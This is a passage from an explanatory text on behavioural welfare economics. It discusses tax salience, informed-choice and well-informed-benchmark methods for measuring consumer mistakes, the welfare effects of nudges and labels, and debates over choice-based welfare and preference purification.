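The new tags might have put some customers off for other reasons, so Chetty and colleagues also compared two taxes on beer, using changes in American states from 1970 to 2003. The displayed price includes the excise tax but not the sales tax. On average, a 1% price increase from the excise tax reduced consumption by 0.84%, but the same increase from the sales tax reduced it by only 0.03%. Part of the gap arises because sales tax also makes other goods more expensive. After adjusting for this, they estimated a θ of 0.06.

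Shoppers knew about the tax but apparently didn't think about it while choosing. Of 91 customers surveyed at the supermarket, three quarters knew the rate to within half a percentage point, and the median customer correctly identified 7 out of 8 products as taxed or untaxed.

To turn θ into a welfare estimate, Chetty and colleagues assume that people choose correctly when they see the full price, and that a tax affects their well-being only through what they buy. The first assumption is reasonable for deodorant but doubtful for beer, because someone who sees the full price may still drink more than is good for her. Comparing the two taxes does not measure that mistake. The second assumption fails if calculating the tax is a nuisance, and the estimate then leaves out that burden.

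### Informing people and watching demand shift

A second approach is to give people the facts they may be missing and see how much more or less they will pay. Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, did this with light bulbs, because buyers may not know or think about what a bulb costs to run. One of their two randomised experiments measured how the same people's choices changed after they received information. If a buyer would pay $1 extra for an efficient bulb beforehand and $4 extra afterwards, she had undervalued it by $3.

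The best subsidy for compact fluorescent bulbs was $3 each, according to a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials. This was more than electricity companies typically offered. But many participants still preferred traditional bulbs after learning the facts, so a ban on those bulbs would do more harm than good. The average wedge alone isn't enough to evaluate a ban, because the harm from a ban depends on how strongly informed buyers prefer the old bulbs.

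This approach assumes that informed choices are correct. If some people ignore or disbelieve the information, their choices barely change and the researcher underestimates the wedge. If talk of energy costs makes people give them too much weight, or if participants want to please the experimenter, the researcher overestimates it. The approach also can't measure a lack of self-control, because a person may know exactly what a snack will do to her and eat it anyway.

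### Using well-informed people as the benchmark

Researchers can study people who already know the facts instead of informing people themselves. Hunt Allcott, Benjamin Lockwood and Dmitry Taubinsky did this for sugary drinks in 2019. They scored people's nutrition knowledge and self-control from 0 to 1, and estimated how consumption varies with each score. Their benchmark was a person with the average knowledge of nutritionists and dieticians (0.92) who says she doesn't drink sugary drinks more often than she should (a self-control score of 1).

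The remaining step turns extra consumption into money. A 1% price cut raises consumption by about 1.39%, so if poor knowledge leads someone to drink 13.9% more, it has the same effect as a 10% price cut. Allcott and colleagues applied this method to 2,619 Americans, recruited mostly through advertisements aimed at soda drinkers. At a price of $5.23 for a pack of 12, the average scores give the following wedge.

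| | Average score | Benchmark | Extra consumption per point of score | Extra consumption | Wedge per pack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition knowledge | 0.70 | 0.92 | 85.4% | 19% | $0.71 |
| Self-control | 0.41 | 1.00 | 82.5% | 49% | $1.83 |

The total of $2.54 differs from their estimate of $2.56 only because of rounding. They add $1.22 for health costs that fall on other people, so the best tax would be about $3.78 a pack, nearly the full price of the drinks in their experiment.

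These results depend on the assumption that people with high scores would otherwise like sugary drinks as much as everyone else does, after the researchers adjust for other differences. People who don't care for sweet drinks can easily say they don't drink too many. In that case, the method counts a difference in taste as a mistake and sets the tax too high. The self-control score deserves the most suspicion because it accounts for over 70% of the wedge and comes from a single survey question about how much people drink.

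### The pragmatic defence

A sceptic could reject any of these assumptions and go back to treating choices as correct. Chetty (2015), in *Behavioral Economics and Public Policy*, replies that economists should start with a policy question and include psychology wherever it improves predictions and decisions. He is using Friedman's defence of as-if models to support behavioural economics. Psychology also suggests new policy tools. Automatic enrolment, for example, raises retirement saving much more than the subsidies on which the American government spends about $100 billion a year.

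He argues that the standard model is no safer a default for estimating welfare than the alternatives. Some American neighbourhoods give children much better prospects without costing more to live in, and families' choice to stay elsewhere fits two explanations. Under the standard model, they have good reasons, so the government should intervene only if other people would benefit. Alternatively, they may lack information or give too little weight to the future, in which case helping them move could make them better off.

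The snack example shows why doubt doesn't justify assuming a wedge of zero. Suppose there is an even chance that everyone overvalues the snack by $4 and an even chance that nobody does. Without a tax, people lose $160 if they are all biased and nothing if they aren't, so the expected loss is $80. With a $2 tax, the loss is $40 in either case.

Chetty also denies that this approach replaces people's judgement with the government's. Economists can ask people how happy they are, observe them in situations where they choose well, or model how their choices depart from their interests. Jonathan Gruber and Mullainathan, for example, used reported happiness to argue that cigarette taxes can benefit smokers.

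The defence is stronger for predictions than for welfare estimates. If a model predicts the wrong effect on saving, researchers will eventually see the error in the data. But if a researcher thinks people buy sweet drinks because they lack knowledge, when in fact they like the taste, her tax may reduce sales exactly as she predicted and still leave people worse off.

### When the policy changes the wedge

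The best tax depends on people's wedge once the tax is in place, which may differ from the one a researcher measured beforehand. For example, Chetty and colleagues calculate that someone who spends $1,000 on a good and ignores a 10% tax loses only about $5, if a 1% price rise would normally make her buy 1% less. By the same formula, ignoring a 30% tax would cost her about $45, so she has much more reason to notice it. An estimate of θ from a small tax may therefore be too low for a large one.

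In *Attention Variation and Welfare*, Taubinsky and Rees-Jones show that a hidden tax does more harm when people's underreaction differs from person to person or changes with the tax rate. The 2,998 online shoppers they studied also underreacted to sales tax on average. The estimated θ was 0.35 for toiletries and 0.06 for beer, which is another reason not to apply one market's estimate to another, though the two studies also used different methods.

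With present bias, the wedge depends partly on when a person pays. The person who counts only half of her snack's $8 in future harm has a wedge of $4. If she can also postpone paying $2 of the price, she counts only half of that $2, and her wedge rises to $5.

Knowing the mechanism can also lead to a better policy than a tax set at the average wedge. Mullainathan and colleagues describe a charge that the government later refunds. If buyers pay $8 extra now and get it back later, those without present bias are unaffected. Present-biased buyers value the refund at only $4, so the scheme feels like a $4 tax and cancels their wedge. In the earlier example, this would remove the whole $80 loss, while the best tax would remove only $40. But if the $4 wedge came from a false belief about the snack, the refund scheme would change nothing, so two groups with the same wedge can need different policies.

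When economists are unsure which model is right, Chetty favours nudges, such as defaults and changes in wording, because he thinks they can change what biased people do without distorting everyone else's choices. This doesn't seem to hold for product labels. Suppose the biased half of snack buyers ignore a health warning, but it makes the other half undervalue the snack by $2. Average demand falls, as the government intended, but the total loss rises from $80 to $100.

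Allcott and colleagues looked for this pattern in two experiments. In one, 1,267 car owners said how much they would pay to lease cars that do 23 or 30 miles per gallon. The researchers compared these answers with what each person said the cars would be worth if petrol were free, minus that person's fuel costs. On average, people overvalued the less efficient car by $135 a year, and it did $50 more in climate damage. Fuel-economy labels reduced what they would pay for it by $59. If the labels had affected everyone equally, the gain would have been $4.36 per car per year. But their effects varied widely and were almost unrelated to people's mistakes, so the result was a loss of 7 cents.

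In the drinks experiment, labels reduced what people would pay for a sugary pack by 43 cents on average, but they had less effect on people with larger wedges. Graphic warnings were a little over a third as effective for people who said they definitely drank too much as for everyone else. The estimates imply that the labels are worth about 10 cents a pack if there is no tax. If the best tax is already in place, they do about 7 cents of harm, because the tax already corrects the average mistake and the labels make the remaining mistakes more varied.

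These welfare figures are small and uncertain, and the car choices were hypothetical. Allcott and colleagues don't expect the exact numbers to hold elsewhere. The evidence that the labels' effects varied widely is stronger, because the researchers measured that variation against a control group that answered the same questions twice without seeing labels.

A nudge can also be unpleasant in itself. People said they would pay about $1 to avoid a pack with graphic warnings, and the 10 cents does not include this cost. In *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, Allcott and Kessler (2019) found that reports comparing a household's energy use with its neighbours' increased welfare. But the usual evaluations ignore the costs to recipients and might overstate the gains by $620 million.

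Taxes and nudges therefore can't be chosen separately. Suppose everyone overvalues the snack by $4, and a $4 tax removes the whole $160 loss from overbuying. If a new label then removes the error for half of the buyers, the tax is $4 too high for them and they lose $80. Cutting the tax to $2 reduces the total loss to $40, but no single tax can eliminate it. Without any tax, the same label would have halved the original loss to $80.

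## Deciding which departures are mistakes

Suppose an adviser who looks after Ann's money is offered $3 for her lottery ticket. Ann values the ticket at $3.70, $1.20 more than its expected value. The adviser should sell if the extra $1.20 is a mistake, but keep the ticket if Ann would still value long shots that highly on reflection. Measuring the correction more precisely won't help him decide. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that even a complete record of her choices wouldn't be enough, so he needs some other reason to treat part of her behaviour as a mistake.

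### Which choices to count

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious answer in 2007 and 2009. They describe a choice by the options on offer and its "ancillary conditions", features of the situation that may affect what a person picks but that a planner considers irrelevant to how good the options are. The planner accepts the person's ranking of two options if it stays the same under all conditions, and otherwise leaves them unranked.

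Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, illustrate this with an experiment by Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler. Students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who were first given the mug and then said which prices they would accept for it valued it at $7.12, although both groups were deciding whether to go home with the mug or the money. Suppose Ann would give both answers. Bernheim and Rangel's planner can conclude that she is better off with the mug than with $3, and better off with $8 than with the mug, but he can't say whether she is better off with the mug or with $5.

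To narrow such gaps, Bernheim and Rangel let the planner discard suspect choices, such as those a person makes when she can't take in the relevant information. The remaining choices form the welfare-relevant domain. The planner could value the mug at $3.12 if he had a reason to discard Ann's selling price, but such a reason is hard to find. Owning a mug seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but as Infante and colleagues point out, that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

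In 2026, Bernheim and colleagues examined how well researchers can identify the choices to discard. They call a choice improvable if a planner would choose differently given the same information, exact knowledge of what the person wanted and a perfect ability to find it. An improvable choice isn't always a mistake, because the effort a shortcut saves may matter more to the person than the better option she misses.

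On this definition, nobody can show that a person wants the wrong things. If someone knows everything about the effects of sugary drinks and still thinks the pleasure outweighs the harm, no further fact would prove her wrong. A researcher can only show that she misunderstood her options or failed to pick the best one by her own standards. Researchers can combine several tests for such mistakes, so a test that misses many bad choices may still be useful. A test that often discards good choices is worse, because the planner would overrule people who knew what they were doing.

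### Three tests that disagree

In the main experiment, 999 Americans chose between bags of coloured tickets. If a choice counted for payment, they received the amount on one ticket drawn from the bag they had chosen. In half of the risky choices, one bag paid a sure amount and the other offered a 10% to 90% chance of $30. The sure amount was $1 above the gamble's expected value half the time and $1 below it otherwise, so someone who cared only about expected value would choose the sure amount in 50% of these choices. In the remaining risky choices, both chances of winning were divided by five to test for the common ratio effect.

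Participants also faced riskless versions of these choices. Every ticket in a bag then paid the same amount, which participants had to work out from a formula. For example, a 50% chance of $30 became a certain payment of 0.5 × $30.

Bernheim and colleagues used the experiment to compare three tests for mistakes. The first, which public economists use most often, is to look for a documented misunderstanding, as in the studies of sales tax and light bulbs. Here, participants filled in a table with the chance and payment for each colour, and a wrong entry counted as a misunderstanding. The second is to discard choices in which people have little confidence. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The third is pattern matching, the reasoning behind Oprea's mirrors, where errors about riskless payments count as evidence that people make the same errors about lotteries.

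The next table shows the risky choices sorted by the first two tests. The common ratio effect is the fall in the share of people choosing the safer option when both options' chances of winning shrink by the same factor.

| Risky choices | Share of choices | Took the safer option | Common ratio effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some misunderstanding | 11% | 67% | 8 points |
| No misunderstanding | 89% | 75% | 15 points |
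| Confidence below 50 | 11% | 43% | −15 points |
| Confidence of 50 or more | 89% | 78% | 19 points |

If the researcher discards the choices people misunderstood, people look as cautious as before, and the common ratio effect remains. Discarding the choices they weren't confident about strengthens both patterns. By that test, the people who don't show the usual caution are the ones choosing badly.

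Pattern matching leads to the opposite conclusion. In the riskless choices, participants picked the option that corresponded to the sure amount 64% of the time, although it paid more only half the time. They also showed a "common ratio effect" of 14 points. The figures for real lotteries were similar, at 76% and 17 points, so caution about lotteries looks like an error too. An adviser who trusted the confidence test would worry about bold clients rather than cautious ones, while one who trusted pattern matching would do the reverse.

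The riskless choices also show that the misunderstanding test misses some mistakes. People who filled in the table correctly picked the larger payment 97% of the time, compared with 65% for those who made an error. But about a quarter of the wrong choices came from people whose tables were correct. They only had to compare two amounts they had just written down, so the test probably misses more when the choice is harder. Adding questions to the table wouldn't fully solve this, because only some people care about a lottery's average payout, and someone who takes a shortcut may still understand the options.

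### What people mean by low confidence

To find out why people lacked confidence, Bernheim and colleagues ran another experiment with 600 people. Participants rated eight possible reasons for doubting the choices they had been least confident in. Four of the reasons imply that the choice could be better: not understanding the options, misapplying one's own criteria, not having thought about one's aims, and relying on a shortcut. The other four, which don't imply this, are seeing more than one reasonable way to think about what one wants, being unsure how an outcome will feel, knowing that the gamble might lose, and finding the options about equally good.

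For the risky choices, people rated a reason from the first group highest in only 22% of cases, and one from the second group highest in 87% (ties count in both). The most common reason by far, in half of the cases, was that the chosen option was risky. Someone who takes a 50% chance of $30 can be sure she has chosen well and still be unsure she will win. For the riskless choices, people rated a reason from the first group highest in 52% of cases, so the same confidence score means different things in the two settings.

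A more exact question didn't help much. When the researchers asked 349 people how certain they were that they had made their best decision, given their preferences and the available information, the figures for risky choices were 38% and 81%. People may not be good at explaining their own doubts, but if we don't believe their explanations, we don't know what their low confidence means and still can't use it to discard their choices. Enke and Graeber may well be right that uncertain people respond less to probabilities, but a planner can't tell from that alone which of those people's answers to overrule.

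### Seeing risk where there is none

Pattern matching works only if people make the same error in both settings. Bernheim and colleagues think many participants instead mistook the riskless choices for risky ones. When participants filled in the tables before choosing, they described at least one riskless option as a lottery in 12% of cases. In those cases, they chose the "safe" option 71% of the time and showed a common ratio effect of 23 points. In the other cases, the figures were 53% and 4 points.

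A reminder that there was no risk also reduced the apparent caution, as in the experiment with 1,200 people. In a separate experiment, 300 people who saw such a reminder picked the "safe" option 56% of the time in the riskless choices and the safer option 77% of the time in real lotteries. If people are cautious about a riskless payment because they think it is risky, they are wrong about the payment, but that doesn't show that their caution about real lotteries is mistaken.

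People also seemed to approach the two kinds of choice differently. Among these 300 people, 82% said they had done some arithmetic for the riskless choices, but only 48% said so for the lotteries. Arithmetic errors had no consistent direction, so they can't explain the apparent caution.

A small part of it may come from people distrusting their own arithmetic. In an experiment with 375 people, when the second option paid more, participants chose it 93% of the time if only the first option required a calculation, but 84% of the time if only the second did. There was little sign of this when the first option paid more.

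Oprea's defence was that inattentive people use the same shortcuts in both settings. If so, people who pass the comprehension questions should also look less cautious about lotteries. In the main experiment they looked slightly more cautious, choosing the safer option 77% of the time against 71% for everyone else. In Oprea's own data they looked less cautious, so inattention may matter more in some experiments than in others.

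Bernheim and colleagues have good reason to reject low confidence and pattern matching, in their current form, as grounds for overruling people's choices. But rejecting a test for mistakes doesn't show that the choices were good. Someone may take a sure $14 over an even chance of $30 for a bad reason that none of the three tests can detect.

### Is loss aversion a mistake?

Loss aversion is particularly hard to classify, because a loss may really hurt. Take the version of Ann who thinks of the status quo as having no shoes and having spent no money, with η = 1 and λ = 2. She doesn't buy $70 shoes that are worth $90 to her, leaving aside any feelings of gain or loss. If she would really have those feelings as the formula describes them, buying would be worth (2 × 90) − (3 × 70) = −30 to her, and she is right to refuse. If she only expects those feelings and would forget about the money by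 the next day, buying would be worth 90 − 70 = 20, and she is making a mistake.

Reck and Seibold (2023), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, ask which policies depend on whether reference dependence is judged a mistake. They study retirement in Germany, where the pension system has a "normal retirement age" and more people stop work at exactly that age than financial incentives can explain. In their simplest model, workers treat this age as a reference point and feel that working beyond it takes away leisure they were entitled to.

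Suppose a worker could earn €30,000 in the year after the normal retirement age but would give up leisure worth €20,000 to him. Because he counts that leisure as a loss, he weighs it at double its value, €40,000, and retires. The government could get him to work the extra year either by raising the normal age by a year, so that he no longer sees the extra year as a loss, or by paying him €11,000 to work past the current age. The table gives the total gain to him and the taxpayer in each case.

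| Policy | If the doubling is a bias | If he really feels the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the normal age by a year | +€10,000 | +€10,000 |
| Pay him to work for another year | +€10,000 | −€10,000 |

The extra €20,000 he attaches to the leisure is, in the last section's terms, a wedge in the first column and part of the leisure's true value in the second. Raising the age helps him in both, so the government can do it without deciding which column is right. The payment is a good idea only if the loss is an illusion, as in the first column.

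Reck and Seibold's estimates follow the same pattern. They find that raising the normal retirement age improves welfare whether or not reference dependence is a bias, while a subsidy for later retirement should be large if it is a bias and modest if it isn't. Taken literally, their simplest model implies that the age should be set as high as possible. They warn against this conclusion, partly because workers may also feel losses of income and might ignore an extreme age. In the published version, Reck and Seibold (2026) report gains only for "local increases" in the age.

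A researcher can't tell from the worker's retirement date which column he belongs in, since he retires in both. She could learn more by asking people who did work longer how bad it was, but Infante and colleagues note that people's reports of their happiness depend on what they are paying attention to when they answer.

### The rational agent inside the shell

Many behavioural economists go further than Bernheim and Rangel and try to work out what a person would have chosen without her errors, an approach called preference purification. In *Nudge*, for example, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein want to make people better off "as judged by themselves". They mean the judgements people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

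Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker turned this idea into a calculation in 2001. In their example, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. She fits prospect theory to the answers, sets λ to 1, replaces the decision weights with the true probabilities, and keeps the estimated utility function. If Ann's adviser did this with the 1992 parameters, he would value her ticket at $1.83 and sell it for $3. Ann would have paid more than the ticket's average payout, but by his calculation she "really" values it at less.

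Infante and colleagues object that this assumes an inner rational agent with complete and consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences when the person chooses. Psychologists have a great deal of evidence about the distortions, but economists simply assume that the agent exists. Slow, deliberate thinking, which psychologists call System 2 and some economists might identify with the agent, probably evolved to help older and faster processes with difficult problems, so there is no reason to expect it to have a full set of consistent preferences of its own.

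To test the idea, Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit from a cafeteria counter, whichever is displayed more prominently. They then imagine a SuperReasoner with Joe's tastes and feelings but no limits on attention, knowledge, intelligence or self-control. The SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him, but these facts may not settle which is better for him overall. If they don't, and he feels drawn to the more prominent item, he breaks no rule of good reasoning by taking it. His choices would then depend on the display just as Joe's do, and the cafeteria's director couldn't use them to find out what Joe truly prefers.

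### Which of Allais's choices is wrong?

The statistician Leonard Savage made Allais's pair of choices when he first saw the problem, even though his theory rules them out. His version had prizes of $500,000 and $2,500,000. He later set aside the 89% of cases in which the two options pay the same, as in Mongin's rewriting, and asked himself whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He wouldn't, so he kept his first choice, reversed his second, and felt that he had corrected an error.

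Infante and colleagues don't object to how Savage made up his mind. But he did it by consulting a third choice that he felt more confident about, and someone else could reasonably trust a different one. Savage's example shows that a person who accepts the axioms can find consistent preferences that he is willing to live with, but it doesn't show the underlying preferences of an ordinary person who makes Allais's choices.

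Bleichrodt and his co-authors' calculation can even reverse the first choice instead of the second. Suppose a person has the 1992 probability weights and the utility function x^0.2. If the utility of $500,000 is set to 1, the utility of $2,500,000 is 5^0.2, or 1.38. With her weights, the first risky option is worth 0.98, so she takes the sure $500,000. In the second choice, the riskier option is worth 0.26 and the safer one 0.20, so she takes the riskier one, as Allais expected. With the true probabilities, the first risky option is worth 1.03, more than the sure $500,000. The calculation therefore changes her first choice and keeps her second, whereas Savage kept the first and changed the second.

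It is also hard to find the error in reasoning that the calculation is supposed to remove. The experimenter has just told the person that she has a 1% chance of winning nothing, and she would say 1% if asked. She seems to have the probabilities wrong only when her choice is compared with a formula that she may never have been trying to follow.

Infante and colleagues would accept a more modest version of the method. A doctor making a decision may need to adjust her patient's answers to fit a usable model, much as an economist mapping unemployment has to assign one address to a man with two homes. She can do this without claiming to have found the patient's true preferences. Bleichrodt and his co-authors sometimes describe their proposal similarly, as the best available way to use "quick and dirty data".

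### Purifying preferences without an inner agent

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who had defended preference purification in a 2012 book, replied that purification doesn't require an inner agent. When a woman cares about her health, knows that sugar binges are bad for it, and regrets every binge, we can say that she would prefer fruit to cake if she were thinking clearly. We don't need a theory of how her mind works to say this. Hausman also thinks that Infante and colleagues rely too heavily on Allais, because some theories of rational choice permit Allais's choices.

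His example is convincing because the woman herself supplies the evidence against her binges. Infante and colleagues also accept that some cases are easy to judge. When several energy suppliers offer the same product, for instance, people who don't choose the cheapest tariff are presumably making a mistake. Joe's case is different if he regrets neither the cake nor the fruit.

Another defence appeals to consistency instead of good reasoning. On this view, a person's purified preferences are those of an imaginary version of her whose beliefs, intentions and preferences all fit together, and who is otherwise as much like her as possible. How she forms her preferences doesn't matter, so the defence doesn't need to assume an inner agent. But defenders still have to explain why an imaginary person's preferences should count. They can answer that these preferences are evidence of what is good for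 the real person, because a coherent set of preferences close to her own is probably a better guide to that than a muddled one.

Several consistent versions may also be equally close. The woman in Hausman's example could become consistent by giving up cake, or by no longer intending to be healthy. A defender can choose between these using common knowledge, such as the fact that good health usually improves people's lives. This is sensible, but the planner then relies partly on his own view of what is good for her.

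When choices vary with the context, a planner may still be able to judge which ones serve people better, but he first has to establish why they vary. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked workers to choose a snack for delivery a week later. Workers were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them would have been hungrier, even though the delivery time was the same. If they wrongly imagined that they would be just as hungry a week later, the planner has a reason to give more weight to the choices made after lunch. If they would have been equally happy with either snack, he has nothing to correct.

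### When there is no exact preference to find

Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, concedes more to the purifiers than Infante and colleagues do. She accepts, for the sake of argument, that expected utility is the correct standard and that people with inconsistent preferences ought to make them consistent. It doesn't follow that an economist can work out what the consistent preferences would be, because there may be several equally good ways to resolve the inconsistency.

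In one of her examples, a person compares three flats by counting their advantages. Flat D beats flat C because it is larger and has a shorter commute. Flat E beats D because it is larger still and closer to nature. But C beats E because it has a shorter commute and is even closer to nature. The person's preferences are circular, so a letting agent could keep taking her money by charging her for each change of mind. She ought to break the circle, and she can do so by reversing any one of the three preferences, but neither the theory nor anything she wants determines which one.

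Someone who makes Allais's choices is in a similar position, since she could become consistent by being either more or less cautious. Thoma suspects that there is often no fact about the person that settles which change would be truer to her attitude to risk. Thoma doesn't offer data for this, but the burden of proof is on the purifiers, because their method needs such a fact in every case.

If a person has no true preference, economists have to fill the gap, and their own values can easily influence how they do it. Thoma points out that writers on nudges tend to assume that people really prefer the healthier snack. Similarly, the correction based on prospect theory makes people neutral towards risk once their payoffs are expressed in utility, although the axioms of expected utility don't require this.

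She recommends either accepting incomplete rankings, as Bernheim and Rangel do, or filling the gaps openly with values such as health, under democratic control. With incomplete rankings, a planner would intervene less often but could still act when people's preferences are clear. Suppose Ann values her ticket at $3.70 when the adviser asks for a price and at $2.80 when he offers her a series of choices. An offer of $2 is then too low and $4 is high enough. If the offer is $3, he has to ask her to make up her mind or decide on grounds of his own.

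### Judging opportunities instead

Robert Sugden, one of Infante's co-authors, has argued since 2004 that economists should ask what opportunities people have, instead of trying to find out what they truly prefer. He thinks economists should respect people's choices even when those choices are inconsistent. He also thinks they should address their advice to citizens, who employ public officials to act for them, rather than to a benevolent planner. A citizen may know that her choices depend on how a shop displays its goods, and still want officials to respect those choices.

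This avoids most of the difficulties above. If Ann can buy the shoes or keep her money, she has the opportunity that matters, and nobody has to decide whether her fear of loss is a bias. Her adviser would tell her about the $3 offer and do what she asks.

But as Hausman points out, people can have plenty of opportunities and still fare badly, and many of us also care about how they fare. The customers who pay too much for energy had the opportunity to pay less, so by Sugden's standard it is hard to say what went wrong. The standard also doesn't help the cafeteria's director arrange her counter, because she has to put something at the front and her customers can buy the same food whatever she puts there. The doctor can't offer her unconscious patient a choice of treatments, so she still has to estimate what he would want.
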